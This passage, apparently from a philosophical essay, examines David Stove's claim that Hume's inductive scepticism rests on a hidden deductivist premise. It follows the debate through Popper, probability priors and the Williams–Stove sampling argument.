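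Some of Hume's statements support a milder reading. In one passage of the *Enquiry* he says only that the instinct behind our inferences "may be fallacious and deceitful". If that were his whole conclusion, his argument would have no gap that required attributing deductivism to him. Stove gives more weight to the many passages in which Hume says that we have no reason for these inferences. Hume also described the sceptic's aims modestly in a 1745 pamphlet, but Stove discounts it because Hume was then seeking a chair at Edinburgh and trying to limit the damage from the *Treatise*.

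Other philosophers also found a hidden deductive standard in Hume. In his *Notes* to the 1982 book, Stove credits Dickinson Miller with the formula "all rational inference is deductive" and MacIntyre with "arguments are deductive or defective". Miller's 1949 article "Hume's Deathblow to Deductivism" treats Hume's argument as an unintended refutation of its own hidden premise. Stove wrote that he first read the article in June 1972, more than a year after he had finished writing his 1973 book. He took the agreement as some further evidence that both of them were right, though he noted that Miller had not cited any passage from Hume to support attributing the premise to him.

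By 1982 Stove thought that Miller's formula and his own earlier wording attributed both too much and too little to Hume. They attributed too much because they treated an argument as reasonable only when it is valid as it stands. That standard makes the remark about the raven unreasonable, but Hume had no quarrel with arguments of that sort, and the weaker line 8 is enough for his conclusion. They attributed too little because they left out the difference between invalid arguments that we can repair and those that we cannot. If invalidity alone condemned an argument, Hume could have stopped after saying that inductive arguments are invalid, and would not have needed his long inquiry into whether anyone could establish the resemblance thesis.

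Stove's complaint of "too little" is that the 1973 wording misses what Hume had against induction. He cannot mean that it is logically weaker than line 8, since anyone who accepts it must also accept line 8. The 1982 version is a clear improvement on this point because the circularity argument contributes to its conclusion.

### What becomes of empiricism

An empiricist who wants a reason to believe that tomorrow's flames will be hot can look only to what people have observed. If she is also a deductivist, she can count those observations as a reason only if they prove that the flames will be hot, either alone or with an acceptable added premise. Because induction is incurably invalid, they do not, so she has no reason to believe it. The same reasoning applies to the next sunrise, the far side of a distant planet and every law of physics.

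A deductive standard does not refute empiricism. An empiricist, in Stove's sense, holds that only observation could supply a reason for a contingent belief about the unobserved. That remains trivially true if there are no such reasons, and Hume could consistently hold both empiricism and deductivism. But a deductivist cannot use empiricism to explain how observation supports science, as empiricists have wanted to do.

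Deductivism alone does not imply scepticism, because it does not tell us which arguments are valid or which premises are available to add. Stove's example of a deductivist who was not a sceptic is John Stuart Mill, the leading English empiricist of the nineteenth century. Mill was interested in arguments that identify a cause by ruling out the alternatives. Suppose a canary was alive when we left the room an hour ago and is now dead, and gas was leaking from the oven in the meantime. We infer that if nothing else caused the canary's death, the gas did. This argument is invalid, because the death might have had no cause. To make it valid, we must add the premise that something caused the death.

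Mill tried to show that we know from experience that every event has a cause, or at least that experience gives us "all the assurance we require for the guidance of our conduct". If he was right, we can learn the missing premise from experience, just as we can learn the colour of the bird on the post. He could then demand that arguments be valid or repairable and still trust induction. His position was consistent, though Stove thinks he was wrong about causes, since the claim that every event has one goes beyond anything people have observed.

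Empiricism alone does not lead to scepticism either. Stove was an empiricist and accepted that induction is incurably invalid, but he believed that invalid arguments can give good reasons. He thought an empiricist could admit that arguments from the observed to the unobserved are weaker than valid ones without becoming a sceptic, as long as he did not also assume that only valid arguments give good reasons.

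A person can accept inductive scepticism without becoming a sceptic about the unobserved. A believer in revelation may agree with Hume that the heat of past flames is no reason to expect future flames to be hot, and still believe on the authority of scripture that nature will continue as it has. Stove compares inductive scepticism to the news that a certain route will not take us where we want to go. We are stuck only if there is no other route, which is what empiricism claims and the believer denies.

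Scepticism about the unobserved therefore depends on three premises together: the incurable invalidity of inductive arguments, deductivism and empiricism. Stove calls deductivism the key premise because nothing sceptical follows from Hume's other premises without it. But the same is true of the invalidity premise, so by that test it is just as important. Stove had a better reason to single out deductivism, since he accepted the other premises and thought this one false. His diagnosis explains how Hume arrived at scepticism, but it gives us no reason to reject deductivism unless we already reject scepticism or have an independent argument against deductivism.

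Stove found no argument for deductivism. Hume did not defend it, since he never stated it, and Stove could not find anyone else who had. The closest he found was a suspicion that when people rate an invalid argument highly, this is "just a fact about us". He replied that people also naturally rate valid arguments highly, and that they are right to do so.

### What Hume proved, and what mathematicians made of it

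Stove considered incurable invalidity a profound discovery but rejected the conclusion Hume drew from it. Francis Bacon, who urged seventeenth-century scientists to rely on experiment, seems to have thought that arguments like the canary one are valid as they stand. Mill knew that they need a further premise, but he eventually lost patience with the question of how to establish it. Stove thought that most working scientists would too.

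In *Our Historical Debts to Hume's Argument for Scepticism*, Stove argues that Hume's discovery changed the theory of probability. Until the mid-eighteenth century, mathematicians had applied the theory almost entirely to games of chance, in which everyone knew that a well-judged bet could lose. If Hume was right, scientific inferences carry the same general kind of risk. Probability theorists in France around 1800 accepted this but ignored his scepticism. Games became a small part of their subject, and Pierre-Simon Laplace claimed "the entire system of human knowledge" for the theory of probability.

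This made one of Laplace's principles, now known as Bayes's theorem, especially important. It gives the probability of a possible cause once we have observed the effects, provided we know how probable the cause was before the observations and how probable the observations would be if the cause were present. Laplace's followers thought they could assess almost any inference this way. Sylvestre Lacroix, who first published a manual of probability in 1816, gave less than half of it to games and repeatedly acknowledged his debt to Hume. He recommended "graduated scepticism", a middle way between scepticism and dogmatism, and thought dogmatism much more dangerous than scepticism because people are naturally inclined to it.

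Inductive fallibilism reached British philosophy slowly. William Stanley Jevons defended it in *The Principles of Science* (1874), and Fowler was attacking Jevons in his 1876 manual. Stove thinks that the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists that included Carnap, did more to spread it in the twentieth century. Its members had seen Einstein overturn parts of Newton's physics. Einstein said he had learned from Hume and the physicist Ernst Mach that no amount of evidence makes a scientific generalisation necessary.

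By then, philosophers who accepted fallibilism but not scepticism had to reject deductivism to be consistent. They therefore had to allow that one invalid argument can be better than another, which Stove calls the fundamental thesis of logical probability. Hume had not intended to support this theory, but Stove describes him as its "patron saint" because he had shown that treating "valid" and "reasonable" as the same thing leads to scepticism.

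The evidence for this history is uneven. Lacroix and Einstein both named Hume as an influence. For the twentieth-century theory of logical probability, Stove relies mainly on timing and on what philosophers would do if they wanted their beliefs to be consistent. But he also thinks that most of them had not made their beliefs consistent. In *The Falsity of Its Deductivist Premiss* he says that the majority were still committed to deductivism without knowing it, since they rejected the theory. That does not follow, because a person can doubt, as Ramsey did, that relations of logical probability exist between evidence and conclusion without holding that all evidence short of proof is worthless.

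### The diagnosis of Popper

Stove used the 1982 reconstruction mainly against Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science. Popper held that scientists test theories by trying to refute them, and that there is never any good reason to believe a theory is true. Franklin explains that Popper denied that a theory becomes more probable when its predictions keep coming true. Stove compared him to a fox who has convinced himself that nobody can ever taste grapes, and then writes many long books on the progress of viticulture.

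Stove thinks that Popper took over Hume's argument. Popper was an empiricist, because he thought that only observation could be a reason to believe a scientific theory. He also accepted that induction is incurably invalid, along with Hume's sceptical conclusion. Stove concedes that Popper never stated deductivism explicitly, but thinks he came closer to doing so than Hume did. The best evidence is Popper's claim that deducibility and contradiction are enough to analyse the logical relations between scientific statements, without a special logic of probability.

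One of Popper's own problems shows what a deductive standard rules out. Suppose someone claims that the probability of a male birth is 0.9, and 51 per cent of all births so far have been male. Most people would say that the record is overwhelming evidence against the claim. But the record is logically consistent with the claim, because an improbable run of births is possible, so a deductivist cannot say that the record is a reason to think the claim false. Popper proposed a rule that allows scientists to regard such a claim as falsified. Stove objected that "falsified" then describes a decision by scientists, not how the record bears on the claim.

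A follower of Popper could reply that science needs only a sensible rule for discarding hypotheses, but he would then have to explain why discarding the figure of 0.9 is more sensible than discarding 0.51. A deductivist cannot give the obvious explanation, which is that the record counts against 0.9 and in favour of 0.51. This is Stove's most persuasive criticism of Popper, because it depends only on what deductivism implies.

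Stove extended the diagnosis to Imre Lakatos, Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, three later philosophers of science whose views he traced largely to Popper. He thought it explained some of their habits of writing, such as putting "confirmed" in quotation marks, or saying that scientists regard a theory as confirmed when the question is whether the evidence confirms it. He also blamed it for their mistakes in deductive logic, arguing that people who allow themselves only deductive relations will begin to see them where there are none. These explanations are more speculative than his criticism of Popper's rule, and they are least convincing for Kuhn, who drew his conclusions largely from episodes in the history of science.

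### Hume's later remarks

Stove believed that Hume outgrew deductivism. He cites the *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion*, published in 1779, three years after Hume's death. In Stove's reading, Hume still holds there that induction is incurably invalid, but dismisses inductive scepticism early in the book. Stove also cites a conversation from the last weeks of Hume's life, in which James Boswell asked him whether a future life was possible. Hume answered that it was also possible that a lump of coal put on the fire would not burn, and he called the idea of living for ever "a most unreasonable fancy".

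Hume's answer fits Stove's own position well. Hume admits that the coal might not burn, but he does not treat this as a reason to doubt that it will. He gives the bare possibility of an afterlife no more weight than that. He also describes one belief about the unobserved as unreasonable, which implies that some others are less so.

These remarks are weaker evidence that Hume had changed his mind. The *Dialogues* are a conversation between invented characters, whose opinions may not be Hume's own. Hume had also already written that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence" in the *Enquiry* of 1748, the same book that contains the argument about induction. If the remark about the coal shows that Hume had given up deductivism by 1776, the earlier remark is evidence that in 1748 he held it inconsistently or not at all.

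## Whether Hume's argument survives without the deductive standard

If deductivism is false, the argument that Stove attributed to Hume fails. That would settle the question only if Hume and all later sceptics needed deductivism. Stove had strong reasons for thinking deductivism false, but Hume probably did not rely on it in the way Stove thought. A sceptic can also accept Stove's examples and still deny that the heat of past flames is a reason to expect future flames to be hot.

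### The lottery

Stove's simplest case against deductivism, from 1982, is a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets. Everyone agrees that knowing only that a player holds either one ticket or none is no reason to believe she will win. Knowing that she holds exactly one ticket is at least a slight reason, and few people would deny it. Stove thought only a hopeless doctrinaire would deny that knowing she holds 999 tickets is a reason to believe she will win.

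A deductivist has to say the same thing in all three cases, because the player might lose in each. In symbols, P(win | one ticket) and P(win | 999 tickets) must both equal P(win | t). But the natural values are 0.001 and 0.999, so they can't be equal. The deductivist must therefore deny that buying another 998 tickets changes what the player has reason to expect.

Stove had already given six counterexamples in *The Falsity of Its Deductivist Premiss*. One is much like the lottery. If 95 per cent of the men born in Greece in the fifth century BC are mortal, and Socrates was one of those men, we have some reason to believe he is mortal.

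Another argument relies on a rule that Stove took from Keynes: if learning e makes no difference to the probability of h, then learning h makes no difference to the probability of e. Suppose that people have observed many Australian birds, and 5 per cent of them were white. This record neither proves that 5 per cent of all living Australian birds are white nor disproves that 95 per cent are, so a deductivist must treat it as irrelevant to both hypotheses. By Keynes's rule, both hypotheses are then irrelevant to the record, which would be just as probable if 95 per cent of Australian birds were white as if 5 per cent were.

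Some arithmetic shows how implausible this is. If 5 per cent of a very large population of birds is white, the probability that a random sample of twenty contains exactly one white bird is about 0.38. If 95 per cent is white, the probability is less than one in a billion billion.

One of the six counterexamples is weaker. Its premise contradicts its conclusion, so it refutes the equation Stove wrote down but not the more careful claim that invalid arguments never *raise* the probability of their conclusions. The lottery and bird examples count against both.

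### Whether the examples beg the question

All these examples depend on the judgement that some invalid arguments support their conclusions better than others, which is close to what a deductivist denies. Stove replied that anyone who argues for or against deductivism must begin with some judgement of support that seems obvious. Deductivism is a claim about how strongly premises support conclusions, so it is not a theorem of deductive logic, and no observation could establish or refute it. Nor is it obvious, since it makes a single exact claim about every invalid argument. Stove therefore thought that countless particular judgements counted against deductivism and none supported it.

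Stove answered a narrower objection more carefully. Two of his six examples concern inductive arguments, such as the argument that Socrates is mortal because many observed men have died. An opponent could object that these examples assume that induction works. Stove replied that they assume only that the observed deaths make *some* difference to the probability that Socrates is mortal. Even someone who thought the deaths made Socrates less likely to die could accept this.

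He conceded, however, that these two examples should not persuade someone who is both a deductivist and an inductive sceptic, and he said that one should use the others against Hume. This is good advice, because an inductive sceptic can calculate lottery odds like everyone else.

### How Popper's followers reply

Alan Musgrave and David Miller, who follow Popper, keep the deductive standard but deny that it makes all beliefs equally reasonable. Musgrave distinguishes a reason for a proposition from a reason for believing it. In his view, evidence short of proof is never a reason for a theory, but we can reasonably believe a theory that has survived serious attempts to refute it.

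A deductivist can use this distinction to deal with the lottery by adding the premise that it is reasonable to believe whatever is very probable. It then follows validly that it is reasonable for the player with 999 tickets to believe she will win.

This reply gives the right answer about the lottery, but the added premise now plays the same role as Stove's degrees of support, and it needs a defence. The corresponding premise for science is that it is reasonable to believe theories that have survived severe tests. This is not a truth of deductive logic, and if we defend it by pointing out how well such theories have done so far, we are arguing from experience again.

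Miller goes further, holding that scientists neither have nor need good reasons for their theories, because argument is for exposing mistakes. Howson (2000) reports in *Hume's Problem* that Miller has compared Hume's argument to Kurt Gödel's theorems, which ended the mathematician David Hilbert's programme for proving mathematics consistent. Miller thinks Hume's argument likewise ended Francis Bacon's hope of founding the sciences on experiment.

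Miller's position is hard to apply to practical choices. Suppose a traveller can cross a river by a bridge that has carried heavy lorries for years or by one that nobody has used. If Miller says that she should take the tested bridge because it is less likely to collapse, he is treating past tests as evidence about the next crossing. If he denies that they are evidence, he needs another explanation of why the tested bridge is the better choice.

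### The bare possibility of error

Stove also had a general argument. Suppose that the player with 999 tickets expects to win, and a friend reminds her that she might still lose. The friend is right, but "it is logically possible to hold 999 tickets and lose" is a necessary truth. Adding a necessary truth r to a premise e gives a premise equivalent to e, so

P(h | e and r) = P(h | e).

If the probability of winning was 0.999 before the reminder, it is still 0.999 afterwards, so she would be irrational to lower her expectations. A report that someone had tampered with the draw could justify lowering them, because it would be new information about the world.

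Stove applied the same reasoning to flames. Tomorrow's flames might be cold, however many hot flames people have observed. This too is a necessary truth, so it cannot be a reason to be less confident that they will be hot. Stove thought Hume and Popper had no other objection, and he called it frivolous to lower one's confidence for that reason.

The argument holds for a perfectly logical person, who has already allowed for the possibility of losing. But someone who thought she was certain to win should become slightly less confident when her friend corrects her.

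A more serious limitation is that Stove's argument defends a probability only after the evidence has raised it. A sceptic who thinks that past flames never raised the probability has no need to lower it. Stove expected this reply and asked why the flames should give no support. If Hume's only answer is that the inference is invalid, Stove has won. But Hume also argued that any attempt to support the resemblance thesis from experience is circular, which goes beyond pointing out that we might be wrong.

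### What Hume meant by "reason"

Hume concluded that our inferences from experience are not founded on reasoning, and scholars disagree about what kind of claim that is. In *Its Further Interpretation and Generalization*, Stove argued that Hume was evaluating these inferences, not making a generalisation about human psychology.

Millican describes two other groups of interpreters. Don Garrett, David Owen and Harold Noonan think Hume was explaining how our expectations arise, and that he denied that reasoning produces them but left open whether they are justified. Tom Beauchamp and Alexander Rosenberg think Hume was talking about justification, but was using his rationalist opponents' narrow sense of "reason", which he wanted to discredit. If either group is right, deductivism was not Hume's own view.

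Some of Hume's words clearly support Garrett and Owen. In the *Enquiry*, he observes that peasants, infants and animals learn from experience, and concludes that "it is not reasoning which engages us to suppose the past resembling the future". Their learning is evidence about where expectations come from, but it hardly bears on whether those expectations are justified.

The circularity argument fits their reading less well. Bad arguments, including circular ones, often persuade people. To show that no argument produces our expectations, Hume would have had to rule out bad arguments as well as good ones. He rules out only the good ones, which suggests he cared whether an argument was good.

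Beauchamp and Rosenberg's reading explains why Hume could attack "reason" and still praise careful experiment. Millican objects that the most influential account of reason in Britain at the time was Locke's, which was not deductivist. Locke held that reason can perceive probable connections as well as certain ones, so a proof that inductive inferences are uncertain would not have troubled him.

Millican therefore thinks that Hume was attacking this belief of Locke's. On this reading, Hume argues that we perceive no connection, not even a probable one, between a loaf's colour and its power to nourish us, and that we infer the second from the first through custom rather than reason. His argument is sceptical about reason, but it does not assume that only proof can justify a belief.

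### Whether Hume stopped at invalidity

The best evidence against Stove is that Hume continued his argument after showing that induction is invalid. If Hume had thought that every argument short of proof was worthless, he would have had no reason to continue. In the *Abstract*, he first says that Adam could not demonstrate that nature will go on as before. He then says he will go farther, and claims that Adam "could not so much as prove by any probable arguments" that the future must conform to the past. Howson regards this second step as the original part of Hume's argument, because philosophers had known since antiquity that the past does not entail the future.

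Stove had a partial answer, since on his reading Hume's word "probable" refers to the kind of premise an argument has, not its strength. His 1982 reconstruction, in which the charge of circularity has a role in the argument, also fits the passage better than the claim that Hume condemned every invalid argument outright.

Much then depends on whether Hume's demonstrative arguments must have necessary premises, as Stove thought. Millican replies with a calculation of the kind Hume discusses. A 2-kilogram body moving east at 25,000 metres per second collides with a 10,000-kilogram body moving west at 4 metres per second. The light body has 50,000 units of momentum and the heavy one has 40,000, so if they stick together, they will move east. The laws of motion are contingent, and Hume says that we learn them only from experience, yet he calls such reasoning "abstract or demonstrative". If his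 demonstrative arguments include all valid arguments, then his probable arguments must be those that are not deductively valid, and he did consider those.

Howson goes further and thinks that Hume also considered using the theory of probability to justify induction and rejected the idea. He bases this on a passage in the *Treatise* where Hume discusses the claim that an event is more likely to fall on the side with the greater number of equal chances. Hume replies that if "likely" just means having more of the chances, the claim means only that the greater number is greater, and it does not explain why we expect that outcome.

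The passage shows that Hume had thought about chances, but it isn't in the section of the *Treatise* where he argues about induction. Millican still finds that the argument in the *Enquiry* omits mathematical reasoning about probabilities, and he credits Stove with making this point against Popper.

Millican also examines the last step of Hume's argument, where Hume concludes that inferences to the unobserved are not founded on reason because they are founded on the resemblance thesis, which is not itself founded on reason. Millican notices that the same pattern fails if "experience" replaces "reason", since Hume holds that these inferences *are* founded on experience although the resemblance thesis is not. One way to explain the difference is that reason would have to supply every link in the chain, while experience has to supply only one. The links would not all have to be valid, so the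 step does not need deductivism.

Hume's argument does need the assumption that any inference from past flames to future heat relies on the thesis that the future will resemble the past, and that this thesis needs support of its own. Someone who believes in degrees of support can reject this assumption and say that past flames directly make future heat more probable. Stove was probably wrong to treat deductivism as a premise of Hume's argument, but he was right that Hume did not consider this possibility when he discussed induction.

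### A sceptic who accepts the lottery

Stove recognised that a person could reject deductivism and still be an inductive sceptic. He thought nobody had done so, because the only known argument for inductive scepticism was Hume's, which he read as having deductivism as a premise. Probability theory provides another argument for inductive scepticism.

Suppose a new machine has succeeded in all ten of its trials, and we want the probability that it will succeed on the eleventh. We can calculate this from the rules of probability only if we start with a prior, which is a set of probabilities we assign before we consider the evidence.

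Eleven trials have 2,048 possible sequences of successes and failures. One prior gives each sequence the same probability. After ten successes, only two sequences are still possible, one ending in a success and the other in a failure. They are equally probable, so the probability of another success is 1/2.

Laplace used a different prior, which gives equal weight to each *proportion* of successes. Eleven trials can produce anywhere from zero to eleven successes, so each of these twelve totals gets a weight of 1/12. Only one sequence has eleven successes, so it gets the whole 1/12. A single failure can occur in any of the eleven trials, so eleven sequences share the 1/12 for ten successes, and each gets 1/132.

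| Prior | Weight of eleven successes | Weight of ten successes, then a failure | Probability that the eleventh trial succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on every sequence | 1/2,048 | 1/2,048 | 1/2 |
| Equal weight on every proportion | 1/12 | 1/132 | 11/12 |

On Laplace's prior, after ten successes in ten trials, another success is eleven times as probable as a failure. By his rule of succession, the probability of another success after n successes in n trials is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 2/3 after one success and 101/102 after a hundred.

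Both priors obey the rules of probability, and both initially assign a probability of 1/2 to success on any given trial. For someone who weights the sequences equally, that probability stays at 1/2 however many successes she observes. For her, P(h | e) = P(h | t) whenever e reports past trials and h is about the next one, as the inductive sceptic claims.

But she is not a deductivist. Suppose we tell her that exactly nine of the ten past trials succeeded, without telling her which one failed. Ten sequences fit this description, and the first trial succeeds in nine of them, so she thinks the probability that it succeeded is 9/10. She also agrees that the player with 999 tickets will probably win. She accepts Stove's judgements about invalid arguments like these but still thinks the machine's record is no reason to expect it to work next time.

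A run of successes can even make another success less likely. If we draw ten red cards in a row from an ordinary shuffled pack, without putting them back, only 16 of the remaining 42 cards are red, so the next card will probably be black. We can conclude this because we know what is in the pack. Our prediction after ten reds depends on what we assumed before drawing any cards.

### The "von Thun" argument

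In *The Falsity of Its Sceptical Conclusion*, a chapter of his 1973 book, Stove claimed to prove that inductive scepticism conflicts with the rules of probability. He called the proof von Thun's argument. If he was right, a sceptic who weights all sequences equally must be making some mistake.

Let Fa be the proposition that object a has some observable property, such as being a flame, and let Fb be the same proposition about object b. The rules of probability give

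P(Fa and Fb | Fa) = P(Fa and Fb | t) / P(Fa | t).

P(Fa and Fb | Fa and t) equals P(Fa and Fb | t) divided by P(Fa | t). If P(Fa | t) is less than 1 and P(Fa and Fb | t) is greater than 0, the result is greater than P(Fa and Fb | t), because dividing a positive number by a positive number less than 1 makes it larger. So Fa raises the probability of "Fa and Fb". Stove counted the argument from Fa to "Fa and Fb" as inductive, and concluded that inductive scepticism is false.

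The two assumptions are very weak. To reject either, a sceptic would have to be certain, before observing anything, that a has the property or that a and b do not both have it. Stove enjoyed the irony that a sceptic would have to be so credulous to avoid the conclusion.

The mathematics is correct, but it implies nothing about the probability of Fb alone. Suppose we toss a fair coin twice. The probability of two heads is 1/4 at the start and rises to 1/2 if the first toss lands heads. The probability that the *second* toss will land heads stays at 1/2. Two heads became more probable only because one of them had already occurred. The same is true of the machine if we weight all sequences equally.

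A sceptic can therefore avoid the proof by restricting the thesis to conclusions that are entirely about unobserved cases, which is surely what sceptics have meant. In the same chapter Stove quotes a formula of this kind from Popper, which says that one object's having a property does not change the probability that another object has it. Popper took this to be the result of Hume's criticism of induction. Two tosses of a fair coin satisfy both Popper's formula and von Thun's inequality, so the inequality does not refute the formula.

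Stove also used the argument against deductivism, and he thought it showed that Hume's premises were inconsistent because they implied both inductive scepticism and its denial. The argument does refute inductive scepticism and deductivism as Stove formulated them, because his equations cover conclusions that are partly about what we have already observed. But this is better evidence that the equations misstate what Hume meant than that Hume contradicted himself.

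### Why the choice of a prior matters

Howson accepts Hume's argument and denies that it depends on a deductive standard. He asks us to consider all the possible worlds in which everything we know is true but the next flame is cold. We have no further information that could make it likely that our world is not one of them, because we have already included everything we know.

Someone who believes in degrees of support will answer that we do not need further information, since what we already know makes those worlds improbable. Howson replies, in his later discussion of probability, that those worlds are improbable on some priors and not on others, and that the rules of probability do not determine which prior to adopt.

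He takes seriously a theorem that seems to refute Hume. If a hypothesis H entails a prediction E, and neither has a probability of 0 or 1, then P(H | E) is greater than P(H), so each successful prediction makes the hypothesis more probable. By another theorem, if the hypothesis that *every* trial in an endless series will succeed has a prior probability greater than zero, then the probability that the next trial will succeed approaches 1 as successes accumulate.

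Howson objects that the positive prior already contains an inductive assumption. An endless series of trials has more possible outcomes than even an infinite list could include. The rules of probability let us give positive probability to only as many outcomes as such a list could hold, so we must give zero to almost all of them. Evidence can support only the outcomes to which we gave positive probability, and Howson argues that by favouring these we assume the kind of resemblance between past and future that Hume said every inference from experience requires.

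We can't choose between the two priors for the machine by using the principle of indifference, which is that we should treat all possibilities equally if we know nothing that favours any of them. Both priors follow this principle, one by treating all sequences equally and the other by treating all proportions equally.

Howson illustrates the same difficulty with a well-known puzzle about wine and water. Suppose we know only that a glass contains at least as much water as wine and at most twice as much. If we spread our expectations evenly over the ratio of water to wine, which lies between 1 and 2, the probability that it is above 3/2 is 1/2. If we spread them evenly over the ratio of wine to water, which lies between 1/2 and 1, the probability of the same mixtures is 1/3. We therefore have to choose how to describe the possibilities before we can apply the principle.

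Samir Okasha, another philosopher of science, is more optimistic. He suggests that Hume's argument works against fixed rules of induction, because any such rule assumes that the world is a certain way, but that a person who revises her opinions as evidence comes in need not follow such a rule. She may then have no rule to justify, but she still needs opinions to revise, and two people who begin with different priors for the machine will still disagree about the eleventh trial.

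### How a believer in inductive probability can answer

Believers in inductive probability can say that the sceptic's prior is not neutral. Someone who gives equal weight to every sequence of 1,000 trials is more than 99 per cent confident, before seeing any, that between 450 and 550 will succeed. She will also still give the next trial a probability of 1/2 after a million successes in a row. On Laplace's prior, the probability of between 450 and 550 successes is only about 10 per cent, which seems a much more sensible view of an unfamiliar machine.

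Howson agrees with Popper about Hume but makes a similar point against him. Popper thought that pure logic requires us to treat the trials as independent, because any other choice would bring in a principle of induction that logic does not supply. Howson replies that claiming one success makes no difference to the probability of another is just as substantial as claiming it makes another more probable. The sceptic therefore cannot prove that the machine's record is no reason to expect another success, and has only assumed it by adopting a prior that treats the trials as independent.

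But the sceptic can turn this against Laplace. Before anyone has tried the machine, Laplace's prior makes eleven successes in a row eleven times as probable as ten successes followed by a failure. It spreads probability evenly over the possible proportions of successes, and therefore very unevenly over the possible sequences. The sceptic can then retreat to the claim that nobody has given a reason for choosing one prior over the other. This is weaker than inductive scepticism as Stove defined it, but it is still uncomfortable for anyone who wants to rely on the machine.

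Another answer is that we may not need to choose an exact prior. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti studied priors on which the probability of a series depends only on how many successes it contains, not on their order. People with such priors will approach agreement as the evidence grows, provided none of them rules out any proportion of successes in advance. Suppose a pessimist begins with the opinion Laplace would have had after seeing five failures. After ten successes, her probability for another is 11/17, or about 0.65, compared with Laplace's 0.92. After a thousand successes, both probabilities are above 0.99.

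This answers people who disagree about how reliable the machine is, but not someone who doubts that future trials will be like past ones. Treating the order of the trials as irrelevant means treating future trials in the same way as past ones, which is a resemblance thesis expressed in terms of probability. The sceptic who gives all sequences equal weight also treats the order as irrelevant, but she has in effect ruled out every long-run proportion except one half.

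Millican (1996), in *Hume, Induction, and Probability*, examined attempts to justify induction using probability, including those of de Finetti, Mackie, and Williams and Stove, and concluded that they all fail. He saw a "small ray of hope" in a method for choosing a prior that he developed from the work of the physicist Edwin Jaynes, but he thought a follower of Hume could doubt its assumptions too. On the whole, he thought Hume appeared to be vindicated.

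Howson agrees about the justification but is less gloomy about the consequences. In his view, probability theory is a logic for reasoning from evidence, as deductive logic is for reasoning from premises. It does not determine which prior to begin with, just as deductive logic does not determine which premises to accept. Someone who starts with Laplace's prior is reasoning soundly when she expects the machine to work again. Hume's argument shows that she could not have reached that conclusion from observation alone, but it gives her no reason to think that relying on the machine is a mistake.

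Stove would have wanted to say more than Howson does. Someone who has seen a million successes and still thinks failure just as likely as success is consistent by Howson's standard, but most of us would call her unreasonable. If we are right, some priors are better than others for reasons beyond consistency. Our confidence in this rests on intuition, as Stove admitted of all such judgements. It is reasonable to rely on intuition about flames, where nearly everyone agrees, but it helps much less with a new machine when informed people start with different expectations and have seen only ten trials.

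## Williams and Stove's argument from samples to populations

In *The Ground of Induction* (1947), the American philosopher Donald Williams argued that we can justify induction without first choosing a prior, and he titled one chapter "That Induction Presupposes Nothing". His argument combines a fact about counting with the kind of inference that leads from "99 per cent of men are mortal" to "Socrates is probably mortal". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Cary Williams* (2013), Williams (1899–1983) kept trying to explain and defend human knowledge when most philosophers found that aim unfashionable. Stove admired him and revived his argument in *The Rationality of Induction* (1986).

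Williams and Stove agreed with Hume that reasoning alone cannot prove anything about unobserved ravens. But they argued that reasoning alone can show that a large sample of ravens makes a conclusion about all ravens highly probable. Hume left arguments of this kind off his list of possible arguments.

### Counting samples

Suppose a box holds five black balls and five white ones, and we take out four. We could take 210 different sets of four. A hundred of them contain two balls of each colour, another hundred contain three of one colour and one of the other, and only ten are all one colour. Mixed sets are more common because there are more ways to choose them.

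The effect is much stronger in large samples. Let r be the share of a population that is black, and k the number of individuals in a sample. If we listed every possible sample of that size, the black shares would cluster around r, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from r) of

√(r(1 − r) / k).

Sample proportions vary most when half the population is black, because r(1 − r) is largest when r is 1/2. For samples of 3,000, the standard deviation is then √(0.25/3,000), or about 0.009. Three percentage points is a little more than three standard deviations, so about 99.9 per cent of the samples fall within that distance of the true proportion. If 95 per cent of the population were black, the standard deviation would be only about 0.004.

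| Sample size | Standard deviation, population half black | Samples within three percentage points of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | about 52% |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | about 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.009 | about 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | all but about two in a billion |

The size of the population does not appear in the formula, which assumes only that the population is much larger than the sample. A sample of 3,000 ravens, the number in Stove's example, is as good a guide to a population of a billion as to one of a million. It is a better guide to a population of 6,000, because it includes half of them. The population must be finite, because otherwise we could not count its samples in this way.

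According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whatever a population's share r is, the proportion of samples of size k that miss it by more than a margin m is never greater than r(1 − r)/(km²). For 3,000 ravens and a margin of three points, this bound is about 9 per cent, far above the true figure of about 0.1 per cent. For samples of 250,000 and a margin of one point, as in the version of Stove's argument in *An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism*, the bound means that at least 99 per cent of samples match.

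### From most samples to this one

If 99 of the 100 balls in a barrel are red and we know nothing else about them, we should be 99 per cent confident of drawing a red one. Williams applied this reasoning to samples. He imagined an enormous barrel that contains every possible sample of a given size, which he called the "hyper-population", and compared collecting a sample to drawing one item from that barrel. For ravens, the argument goes as follows:

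1. At least about 99.9 per cent of the possible samples of 3,000 ravens match the whole raven population to within three percentage points.
2. This is a sample of 3,000 ravens.
3. So this sample probably matches the raven population.
4. In this sample, 95 per cent of the ravens are black.
5. So probably between 92 and 98 per cent of all ravens are black.

The last step depends on the symmetry of matching. If the sample is within three points of the population, the population is within three points of the sample. The philosophers William Kneale and Max Black suspected Williams of hiding an inverse inference in this step, like Laplace's reasoning from observed effects to their probable causes. Millican defends Williams. He regards the step as mere arithmetic and thinks the substantive inference is the earlier move from "most samples match" to "this sample probably matches".

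Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes an approximate proportion, not a law. If all 3,000 ravens in the sample had been black, 3 per cent of the population could still be some other colour, or 30,000 birds in a population of a million. To expect the next raven to be black, we would have to reason again from a proportion to a single case, and we could do so only if we knew of nothing unusual about that raven.

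The sampling argument was one of four proofs in Stove's book. In *Some Remarks on the Rationality of Induction*, the computer scientist Bipin Indurkhya (1990) argues that the other three refute theses that inductive sceptics do not hold. He takes the sampling argument more seriously, but thinks that it relies on an unstated assumption about randomness and that Hume's scepticism still stands once we state that assumption.

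### Whether the sample has to be random

Several reviewers had made the same complaint about Williams's book or Stove's. In 1987 Marcus Giaquinto asked readers to suppose that many ravens are not black but live in remote regions, where people rarely see them and, when they do, mistake them for other birds. Most large samples of ravens would still match the population, but the sample people actually collected would probably contain too many black birds. Giaquinto concluded that we need to know how someone obtained a sample before we can call it probably representative.

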